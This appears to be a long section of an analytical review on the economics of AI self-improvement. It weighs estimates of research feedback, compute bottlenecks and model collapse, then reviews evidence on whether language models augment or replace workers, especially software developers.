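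If his claim that the transformer is close to optimal were true of software in general, it would settle the question, because A would soon reach a ceiling whatever the value of r. Past progress is some evidence against a nearby ceiling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation needed to match GPT-2's training loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Children's efficiency at learning also suggests that better methods are possible, though perhaps not with transformers. Other parts of the software clearly have low ceilings. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, research can at most double its speed.

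### Estimates of r

If algorithmic efficiency has grown at a steady pace, r is roughly the number of times it doubled divided by the number of times yearly research effort doubled over the same period. Cunningham and eight other economists assume that both tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1.

An r of 1 is the dividing line between speeding up and slowing down, so when an estimate is close to 1, small errors in the data can change the conclusion. Published estimates of algorithmic progress in frontier models run from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. If effort triples each year, the low estimate gives an r of 0.8 and the high one gives 2.1. The growth of effort is also uncertain, because effort combines researchers, experiments and the running of AI agents, and developers don't publish how they divide their spending among the three.

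Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, argued in 2025 that automating AI research could well set off a software intelligence explosion. A follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, varies r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, and assumes that software eventually reaches a limit. Once AI can do all of AI research, they estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress at recent rates would take less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. These estimates depend heavily on judgment because nobody has measured most of the inputs, but they allow for a wide range of outcomes, including many in which the loop fades.

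### When AI researchers have to wait for chips

AI progress takes chips as well as research labour, because researchers need to run experiments to find out which of their ideas work. The simple model includes only the labour. If a laboratory suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips for experiments, most of them might spend their time waiting for chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs with a formula that economists often use for capital and labour:

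F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is effective research effort, K is the computation available for experiments, and L is research labour, human or AI. The weight γ (gamma) sets how much computation counts. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily computation and labour can replace each other. At 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above 1, each is a good substitute for the other.

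When σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to F = 1 ÷ (γ/K + (1 − γ)/L). If γ is one half and both inputs start at 1, F starts at 1. As labour grows without limit and computation stays fixed, the second fraction approaches zero but the first stays at one half, so F never exceeds 2. The table gives F for other elasticities, also with computation fixed.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
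|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

If σ is below 1, research effort reaches a ceiling. Progress must then eventually slow as improvements get harder to find, unless discoveries make later ones easier (a negative β). Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

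The ceiling on this speedup could still be high. If σ is 0.7 and λ is close to 1, research could at first go nearly five times as fast. The field would then make dramatic progress for a year or two, even if the feedback loop later weakened.

There is little evidence on σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour in AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's view that nobody had a good estimate for AI research, but that inputs elsewhere in the economy are often poor substitutes for each other. One well-known estimate for capital and labour in American manufacturing is about 0.7.

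Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ directly, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared the amount of computation per employee with the price of computation relative to wages. As computation became much cheaper, the companies bought so much more that it took up a growing share of their research spending, which happens when computation can replace employees' work. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would make an explosion possible.

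They then measured computation by the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its best model. Models grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies still spent a growing share on computation. Buyers do this when they can't do without the input that has become more expensive. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing without more experiments.

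Both estimates rest on weak data. The researchers couldn't see how much computation each company used for experiments, so they assumed it was always one third of what the company used for training. This means the number of frontier-size experiments a company can run never changes, so the second estimate provides little evidence about what happens when that number changes. Epoch AI has since estimated that only 10% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went into final training runs, which suggests a very different proportion.

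The formula itself is also doubtful far from the conditions in which anyone has measured it. With a σ of 0.5 and equal weights, it implies that a laboratory with today's researchers and a single abacus could at most double its progress if given unlimited computing power, which is absurd. The elasticity probably changes as the mix of labour and chips changes, so a figure from the past ten years is not a reliable guide to what a million AI researchers would do with today's chips.

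Whether computing limits would stop AI from accelerating its own improvement depends heavily on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand tests with the computation needed for one full-size test. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this gives only a one-time gain if the required size stays at a fixed fraction of the largest model. If AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small tests, the shortage of chips would matter less and less. Architectures are hard to judge from small tests because some advantages appear only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the amount of training computation. Once an AI reached that limit, it would gain nothing from inventing better algorithms unless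 the computation increased.

Training also sets a minimum time for each round of the loop. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* makes this argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thought an intelligence explosion might take weeks or hours. Each redesigned model needs a new training run, and a machine can't quickly build or rent many times the world's supply of chips. The essay's chip counts are out of date, but the argument holds with newer ones. On the figures given earlier for the Colossus 2 data centre, repeating Grok 4's training would take about 10 days, and a run ten times as large would take about 100. Developers can improve a finished model without starting over, and better algorithms shorten the runs, but an explosion within hours still looks very unlikely.

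People could also slow the loop. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, Newman estimated that automating half of the tasks in AI research is roughly like doubling the number of researchers, and automating 90% is roughly like having ten times as many. Until AI can do the remaining tenth, people have to do it at their usual speed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this limit by assuming that better technology lets the same chips do more AI research and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Running more copies of an AI researcher doesn't help with a task that none of them can do. The model leaves out the computation needed for experiments, so it may overstate how easily an intelligence explosion could happen.

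### What laboratories report

By 2026, models were doing a large share of the work at the companies that make them, by the companies' own measures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a move from chatbots that supplied snippets of code to agents that write whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite its finding that the average engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They also cite a test of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

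In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. The same month, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct it and choose the priorities.

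The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart showing that its median researcher used almost no AI computing in February and about $600 worth a day by late August. He guesses that the steep rise after July came when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also reported that the share of its research computation used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

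All of these figures are self-reported, and most measure activity. An engineer who merges eight times as much code may not make eight times as much progress, and a high bill for agents could reflect wasted work. If research effort has grown this fast while progress has continued at its old pace, r is lower than the historical record suggests.

In September, Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing no improvement. The later OpenAI results described above are harder to interpret that way, but completing more tasks doesn't necessarily make the whole field move faster.

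Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop already sustains itself. They measured ability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, where a one-point gain takes roughly 15% more effective computation. If r is 1, maintaining the pace after software improves by 15% takes about 15% more research effort. In that case, unless the developer adds staff or chips, progress will slow if each extra point on the index makes research less than about 15% more productive.

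Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025. Studies from around that time found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which implies a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

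The researchers conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it appears to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a twofold gain comes to only about 4% a point. The gain in research as a whole should be smaller still, because labour is only one input to research.

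But their threshold is as uncertain as r. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year while effort triples, the threshold drops to about 7%. Anthropic's fourfold gain would then be enough, though a twofold gain would not. An average over 16 points also hides any recent increase, and the latest models probably help researchers far more per point than the early ones did. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the researchers call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

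The speed of progress alone is a poor test of whether AI self-improvement sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, that compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger effects in later rounds. A laboratory could pass 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration, or progress very fast while below 1 because it was buying more chips. METR's November finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is therefore important evidence, but it doesn't establish that self-improvement would continue without more chips and people.

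Agents may also be doing the easiest part of the research. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare them to a robot that picks the low apples and leaves the high ones to people. The robot saves a lot of time at first, but a second robot of the same kind adds little. The NanoGPT contest, where agents added little, fits this model. People had found 82 improvements that together made the training 33 times as fast, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Leading contestants said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Agents can work through many more failed ideas than people can, but each one that needs a training run still takes chip time.

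A self-improvement loop can also speed up briefly and then stop because AI improves only some of the software. Suppose two processes each take half of the computation needed to train a model, and AI reduces one of them to almost nothing. Training then takes about half as much computation as before, and further gains have to come from the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as with code that makes a chip run faster, and less with new architectures.

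Premise 5 is therefore plausible but unproven. A shortage of chips would stop a software-only explosion if experiments and labour are poor substitutes for each other, but the evidence in the best available study is too weak to show whether they are. The premise is much weaker if the developer can spend revenue from better models on more chips, because K then doesn't have to stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues find that this economic feedback makes acceleration easier to sustain, though the process takes longer because someone has to build the chips and data centres.

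### Thorstad's case against the singularity

*Against the singularity hypothesis*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, disputes the claim that machines will become many times more intelligent than any person within months or years. Thorstad argues that people should consider such a singularity unlikely unless they find much stronger evidence for it. Riley Harris summarises the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum.

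One of Thorstad's reasons is that easy discoveries come first. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but only because the industry greatly increased its research as research productivity fell by a factor of 18. He adds that any component that is hard to improve can hold back the rest, and that money and physics also limit progress.

A steep fall in research productivity, like the one in chips, doesn't by itself rule out a runaway. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over those 43 years. If productivity fell 18-fold while the pace stayed the same, research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore still produced about five doublings of the transistor count (an r of about 5), even though discoveries became much harder to find. If better chips had automatically supplied the researchers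 to design the next ones and the factories to make them, progress would have accelerated. AI software, however, may have a much lower r.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in hardware has brought roughly linear gains. This is a strong objection to the idea that each machine will design a successor that is smarter by the same proportion. It matters less to the growth model, where doubling A means running twice as many AI researchers, not making each one twice as intelligent. A thousand more researchers of ordinary ability would still speed up the work if they had enough chips.

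Thorstad also disputes arguments for runaway improvement. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He gave the example of Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more capable than most people but helped to invent the computer. Thorstad replies that this example supports the claim at one point in history but doesn't show that it holds at every step, as runaway improvement would require. He similarly criticizes Nick Bostrom for treating the steady doubling of computer capacity as the result of roughly constant effort, when effort had been rising fast.

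In the comments on Harris's summary, one reader objects that standard growth models predict ever faster growth despite strong diminishing returns, if AI can do most work and output can buy more AI. According to a reply, the paper treats diminishing returns as only one of several reasons for doubt, and the burden is on those who expect a singularity to produce an argument strong enough to overcome them. Thorstad's criticism of the arguments for a singularity is mostly fair. But those are old arguments about intelligence in general, and by 2026 there were at least rough measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research.

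### Training on a model's own output

Another objection, which would apply even with unlimited chips, is that models trained on their own output degrade unless they get information from outside. A paper that first circulated in January 2026 made this argument. A later version, *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026), narrows the argument and corrects parts of it.

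Suppose a model writes 1,000 sentences, and its successor learns only from those. A fact that the first model mentions in one sentence out of 1,000 on average has a 37% chance of not appearing at all, in which case the successor can't learn it or pass it on. Over many rounds, rare facts disappear and mistakes build up, which researchers call model collapse. A successor that copied the first model perfectly would avoid the collapse but be no better than the original.

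Outside information can prevent this, and may do so even if its share of the training material keeps shrinking. In Zenil and colleagues' simplest model, each round removes a fraction of the remaining error equal to the share of outside material in that round's training. If the share is a half in the first round, a third in the second, a quarter in the third and so on, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 rounds, when the share itself has fallen to 1%. But if the share starts at a half and halves each round, 29% of the error never goes away. Zenil and colleagues therefore withdraw the claim that the share has to stay above some fixed minimum.

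Zenil and colleagues also accept that the outside information can come from sources other than people. An AI that runs experiments, measures how fast its code is, or submits proofs to a checking program is learning from more than its own output. Reward training already works this way. They say that recent systems such as Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra are no longer purely statistical language models, so their main argument applies only partly to the systems most likely to start a loop of self-improvement.

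The objection is still strong when there is no outside check on whether an idea is good. If the same kind of model proposes a research plan, judges it and trains on the result, a rising score may only mean that its proposals match its own judgments more often. The remedy is usually an experiment, which provides outside information that prevents collapse, but experiments in AI research require more computation.

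### From faster research to faster growth

AI research might accelerate without the wider economy doing so. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy. Narrow abilities are enough for AI to accelerate its own improvement. A system could become very good at speeding up training code and proving theorems but remain mediocre at running a hospital, for which there is less data and no quick test of success. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, although a discovery such as a more efficient way to learn could turn it into a broad one.

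The economic case for explosive growth depends on replacing labour. In ordinary growth models, doubling all the machines and all the workers doubles output, and better ideas raise it further. People can invest output in more machines, but they can't quickly increase the number of workers, which keeps growth steady. If AI and robots could do every job, people could invest output in more workers too. Those workers would produce more output and more ideas, and growth would speed up until some other input ran short.

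Slow parts of the economy limit total output in the same way that a shortage of chips limits research. Suppose AI made a fifth of the economy almost infinitely productive and left the rest unchanged. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two parts, total output would rise by at most 25%. Spread over ten years, that adds a little over 2 percentage points to annual growth. If AI did the same for 90% of the economy, output would rise tenfold, or by about 26% a year for a decade. Only the second case would take growth far outside its historical range, and it would require machines that can build, transport, repair and care for things.

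Nautilus' *A reality check on superhuman AI* makes a similar objection to Leopold Aschenbrenner's picture of robot factories spreading across the Nevada desert. The factories would need materials, other machines to mine and transport them, and somebody to build those machines. A company can't greatly increase production of one advanced product unless its suppliers, and their suppliers, do the same. Many of the steps also need permits or human labor, which slow them down. Capable robots could eventually do much of this work, so the objection is a better argument for a delay than for a permanent limit. But robots are less advanced than language models, and the delay could last many years.

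Politics could further limit computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led to at least 20 American data-centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion.

AI has had little effect on output so far. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, or less than half a per cent a year. Executives could be badly wrong if models suddenly improve, but they would have to reorganise their firms around AI, and most don't yet expect to do so quickly.

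## Whether the models assist workers or replace them

Most executives said in 2026 that AI had not changed employment at their firms. That fits conclusion B, that the value of LLMs will lie mainly in augmentation. But firms might be keeping their workers because computing costs too much, because models make too many mistakes to work alone, or because reorganising a firm takes years. Only cost would bear out the argument from inefficient computation. Each reason predicts something different:

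| Why people keep the work | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Computing is too expensive | Firms ration it, and replace people as its price falls |
| Models are unreliable | Firms buy plenty of it, and people spend their time checking and correcting |
| Firms reorganise slowly | New projects gain much more than old ones |

### Scarce computation and comparative advantage

In *Use Agents or Be Left Behind*, Dettmers (2026) makes the best case that scarce computation will keep people in work. He argues that because chips are finite, even agents that can do any task can't do every task at once, so people will want to decide what they work on. For example, few people would let an agent invest their retirement savings without instructions, but someone might tell it how much risk they accept and let it work out how to hedge. He concludes that some work will always need a person's preferences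 and taste, even if AI does 90% of it.

This shows that somebody has to choose, but not that many people will have jobs. A firm with 100 bookkeepers doesn't need 100 people to decide that it wants its books kept. Dettmers also concedes that agents can do some of the directing.

Economists have a stronger version of the argument, called comparative advantage. Suppose an hour of computation can produce either $200 of research or $30 of bookkeeping, while an hour of a person's time produces $25 of bookkeeping. The machine is better at bookkeeping, but using it for that instead of research loses $170 of value an hour. So while computation is scarce, its owner uses it for research and leaves the bookkeeping to the person.

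The machine would need 50 minutes to do what the person does in an hour. No employer will pay the person more than those 50 minutes cost:

| Rent for an hour of computation | Cost of 50 minutes | Who keeps the books |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $167 | The person, for up to $25 an hour |
| $30 | $25 | Either |
| $5 | $4 | The machine, unless the person accepts about $4 an hour |

The rent on chips falls when there are more than enough of them to do all the valuable research. A human bookkeeper then loses the protection that high rents gave against being replaced, even if the machine has not become any better at bookkeeping.

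Better software can also remove the person's protection while chips stay scarce. If an hour of computation could do ten times as much bookkeeping but no more research, owners would move chips into bookkeeping. The price of bookkeeping would fall until an hour of computation earned $200 in either use, and the person's hour would be worth about $17. If the software became ten times better at both, the person would be safe at first, because the research given up to do bookkeeping would also be worth ten times as much, but the most valuable research would run out sooner.

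The price of computing already reflects what a chip's owner could earn by using it another way. A provider that could earn $200 an hour from research on a chip wouldn't rent it out for $2. Agents have done ordinary office tasks for 4% to 10% of what people charge, so computing isn't scarce enough now to protect people from competition on those tasks. A severe shortage of chips could change this by raising the price of computing.

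Comparative advantage also does not guarantee a living wage. *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* (Benzell and Fradkin) discusses a version of the argument in which AI compares to people as people compare to ants, and trade between AI and people might still be worthwhile. Horses are a less encouraging comparison, because they could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but the work was often no longer worth the cost of their feed. *Notes on a World with Generative AI* (Askitas, 2025) reports that the number of horses in the United States fell from 27.5 million in 1920 to about 4.5 million in 1959.

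### An economy in which computers can do all the work

The economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what happens if computers can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing. For each kind of work:

X = L + Q/α

X is the amount of work done, L is the amount people do, and Q is the computation used. The number α (alpha) is the computation needed to replace one unit of human work. In the bookkeeping example, α is 50 minutes of computation per hour of a person's time.

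Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. He proves that computers eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If some bottleneck work were left to people alone, the amount of it would stay fixed while everything else grew. The work would become more and more valuable until it was worth using computation to do it.

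A person's wage then can't exceed the value of the computation that would replace them. People move to the work they can do that takes the most computation to replace. If replacing an hour of a nurse's record-keeping takes 1 unit of computation and replacing an hour of bedside care takes 1,000, the nurse does bedside care, and the hourly wage is capped at the value of 1,000 units. Supplementary jobs can stay human, but only because they pay less than the value of the computation needed to automate them.

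Workers as a group don't become poorer in this model. Restrepo reasons that some of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. But their share of total income falls towards zero as computing grows. If all work is a bottleneck and the world's computers can do 99 times as much as its people, workers receive 1% of income.

In Restrepo's model there is no singularity, because output grows only as fast as computing power allows, but machines take over all the essential work instead of remaining aids to people. Growth could still be very fast. When computers also do the science, output grows (1 + 1/β) times as fast as computing power, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and computing power grows 5% a year, output grows 10% a year.

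The claim that workers don't lose holds only if no other resource is scarce. A zone without AI would have to bid against everyone else for land and energy. Korinek and Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), add a fixed supply of minerals to a similar model and find that wages start falling at a lower level of automation. If automation becomes complete, wages fall to the return on capital, which is what a machine doing the same work would earn.

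How long scarce computing capacity protects workers from replacement depends on α, the amount of computation needed to replace one. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²² FLOP per second. If replacing a worker took as much computation as Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain, that capacity could replace only 10 million people. But a model writes a page with thousands of times fewer operations than a brain, so the same chips running at a tenth of their peak speed could match about 7 billion people writing all day. They could match far fewer people doing real office work, because agents need much more computation than short answers do.

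The paper's main point is that α varies greatly between jobs. Moving around and handling objects come easily to people but can take enormous amounts of computation, while mathematics is the reverse. If automating some essential physical work takes too much computation, people could keep doing it for a long time, or indefinitely if computing power stops growing. This is a plausible argument for people keeping physical jobs, but it doesn't apply to office work.

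In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue that cost could delay full automation for a long time, since many tasks still cost orders of magnitude more with AI than with people. They cite an earlier analysis of computer-vision systems, which found that employing people for many tasks would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also doubt Restrepo's assumption that enough computation can make up for any lack of a human touch. Sport, for example, is valuable largely because the competitors are people.

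Later results have weakened their example of a task that might need far more computation. In October 2025 they noted that the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2 was 16%, against an average of 62% for people. Four months later a general-purpose model scored 77% for less than a dollar a task. The price of language models has also fallen by more than half per year. If a task costs 1,000 times as much with AI as with a person, the costs become equal after ten years when the AI cost halves each year, but after a little over four when it falls to a fifth each year.

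How suddenly workers feel the change also depends on what limits automation. In Restrepo's model, if the limit is computing power, firms automate each job gradually as chips become plentiful, and total wages rise throughout. If the limit is knowing how to automate the work, firms automate a task as soon as a model can do it, and wages in an occupation can drop abruptly. Agents cheaply do the office tasks they are capable of, so know-how looks like the tighter limit for that work. The change could therefore be more abrupt than one would expect from the cost of computing.

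### Whether statistical prediction leaves judgement to people

Another argument that the models will assist workers rather than replace them doesn't depend on cost. Askitas compares LLMs to the autoregressive models that economists use to forecast a number from its own past values. These work well until something happens that couldn't be predicted from those values. His example is Volkswagen's share price, which fell by nearly 30% within days in September 2015, after the company admitted to cheating on emissions tests. He thinks LLMs have the same weakness. They can recombine what people have written, but a truly new idea has left no trace in their training text, so he expects human judgement to remain essential.

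The Volkswagen example doesn't show a difference between models and people, though. Most investors didn't foresee the fall in the share price either, or it would have happened sooner. They lacked the information, and once the company had confessed, a model could read about it as easily as they could.

LLMs also do more than extend their training text, since GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and proved results that mathematicians had left open. Most human research would count as recombination if this work did.

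Askitas also argues that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. If one fills in "The capital of X is Y" with a random country and a random name from a database of about 25 million places, only about one sentence in 25 million is true. But training moves most of a model's probability to the right answer, at least for well-known facts, so one can't tell how often a model makes errors by counting the possible ones.

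His argument is stronger for tasks where nobody can say in advance what a good answer looks like. Models have done badly, for example, at designing tests of AI systems and at working out what users want. These failures are good reasons to keep a person in charge today, but they reflect current performance and don't follow from how the models work.

Even if some work always needs human judgement, that might not protect many jobs. If 20 analysts each spend a tenth of their time on judgement and models take over the rest, two analysts could do all the judging.

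### Software developers' output

In early 2025, METR ran a well-known experiment on AI and productivity. It recruited 16 experienced developers to work on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each of 246 tasks whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, although the developers had expected AI to save them time and afterwards believed that it had.

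METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. The true gain was probably larger, because many developers stayed out of the study rather than do half their tasks without AI, even for $50 an hour, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 without it.

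Workers report much larger gains in surveys. In May, METR (2026) reported that technical workers thought AI made them three times as fast, although they estimated a smaller rise in the value of their work. Looking back, they thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first experiment was finding a slowdown. The survey and the experiment covered different groups, but the comparison is a good reason to discount what people say about their own productivity.

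He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools, so cost was no obstacle. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling output within twelve months, measured in pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months.

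Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of this increase came from changes that affected everyone, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI raised the number by 46%. Two stricter methods estimated increases of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level, though the researchers think those methods understate a gain that grows with use. Developers didn't reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

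Total pull requests at this company grew 3.1-fold, faster than output per developer, which implies that about one and a half times as many people were writing code. So AI didn't reduce their number there. Some of the newcomers may have been managers, whose output rose by about 86% when they adopted AI.

But people did withdraw from part of the work. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The share that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share they commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share that software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The company didn't undo changes more often than before, but that measure misses many defects, including those that make the code harder to maintain.

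More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work alone:

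| Measure | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The researchers attribute the decline to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows, which makes the two very poor substitutes. With that elasticity, equal weights and fixed human effort, the formula given earlier for computation and research labour implies that doubling AI's output raises the final result by 21%, and that unlimited AI output raises it by only 26%.

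Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps increased, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. Either many of the extra apps weren't very good or customers hadn't found them yet. The study can't measure quality directly and leaves out most software that companies build for internal use, where much of the benefit may be.

A broader estimate of the gain in output is even smaller. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) reports that AI writes an estimated 29% of Python functions in the United States, and that this raised developers' quarterly output by 3.6%. The gain went to experienced developers, with no significant benefit for those early in their careers.

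A few workers can gain far more than the average. Epoch AI found a small but growing share of days in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on which one person contributed work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models made those time estimates, so they are uncertain. But if they are roughly right, some people working with agents already do several people's work.

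### Delegated tasks and young workers

Anthropic's Economic Index classifies conversations with Claude by whether users work with the model or hand it the whole task. In September 2025 it reported that the share in which users simply handed over a task had risen from 27% to 39% in eight months. Among businesses that connected Claude to their own software, 77% of use was automation, partly because a program sends the requests and no person is there to discuss them. An employee who delegates a task may move on to the next one, so delegation doesn't necessarily eliminate jobs.

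Paid freelance projects are a harder test, because the customer wants a finished product. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, gave agents 240 projects that freelancers had already completed. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. Agents mostly failed by leaving work unfinished or doing it badly, so cheaper computing alone wouldn't have made their work acceptable. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is no longer a good guide to what they can do.

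Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford have drawn some of the most direct evidence on jobs from American payroll records. In August 2025 they reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall. The declines were concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. In their August 2026 update, they found that young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement.

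AI may not be the main cause of the decline. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022. Dettmers blames the pandemic and financial conditions for most of software engineers' difficulty finding work. The Stanford researchers compared workers within the same firms, which accounts for anything that affects all of a firm's employees equally, but not for a decision to stop hiring junior programmers after hiring too many. The decline also started around the time ChatGPT came out, before many firms could have reorganised around it. The gap has continued to widen, though, which is harder to explain by a hiring boom that ended years ago.

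If AI is responsible for firms hiring fewer junior developers, the same use of it may assist one worker and replace another. A senior developer with an agent can take on the small fixes that a junior colleague used to do, so the firm may not hire a junior.

Askitas worries that there will be too few experts in the future if firms stop hiring beginners, because people become experts by doing simple work, badly at first. A firm that cuts junior jobs saves money now, but the later shortage of senior staff affects every employer. He suggests taxing firms that replace junior staff with AI or supporting those that keep training them.

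### Cost, reliability and slow reorganisation

Cost explains little of what these studies found. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer a month in April 2026. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour for a software engineer, that is about seven hours' pay, so the tool would pay for itself by saving a developer one working day a month. The company could have spent much more on computing for each developer before the bill approached a salary, yet it kept its developers and hired more.

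Reliability explains more than computing cost does about whether the models assist workers or replace them. Developers still decide what to build, and each reviewer there handled about twice as many pull requests as before. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that growth is limited by the cost of human checking, not the cost of automation. If firms add agents without enough oversight, they produce work that looks valuable but isn't.

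Dettmers found the same problem when he tried hard to automate his own email and failed. Reading a message took him a minute and answering it took 30 seconds. With an agent, he still had to read enough to know what he wanted to say, and then read and correct the agent's draft. Those steps would have taken him just as long if computing were free.

There is also good evidence of slow reorganisation. The company's announcement of its target had little immediate effect, and developers' gains kept growing for at least nine months after they started using AI. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones. Newer code also uses more modern technology, which models may handle better, so some of that difference may be due to the models' reliability.

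Reliability and reorganisation are hard to separate because a firm's decision to trust a model is part of how it reorganises. The company let nearly a third of its pull requests through without human review, though people had recently reviewed almost all of them. Other firms could remove people from more steps as models improve, without waiting for cheaper chips. Some may do so too early, before they know how many mistakes the reviewers would have caught.

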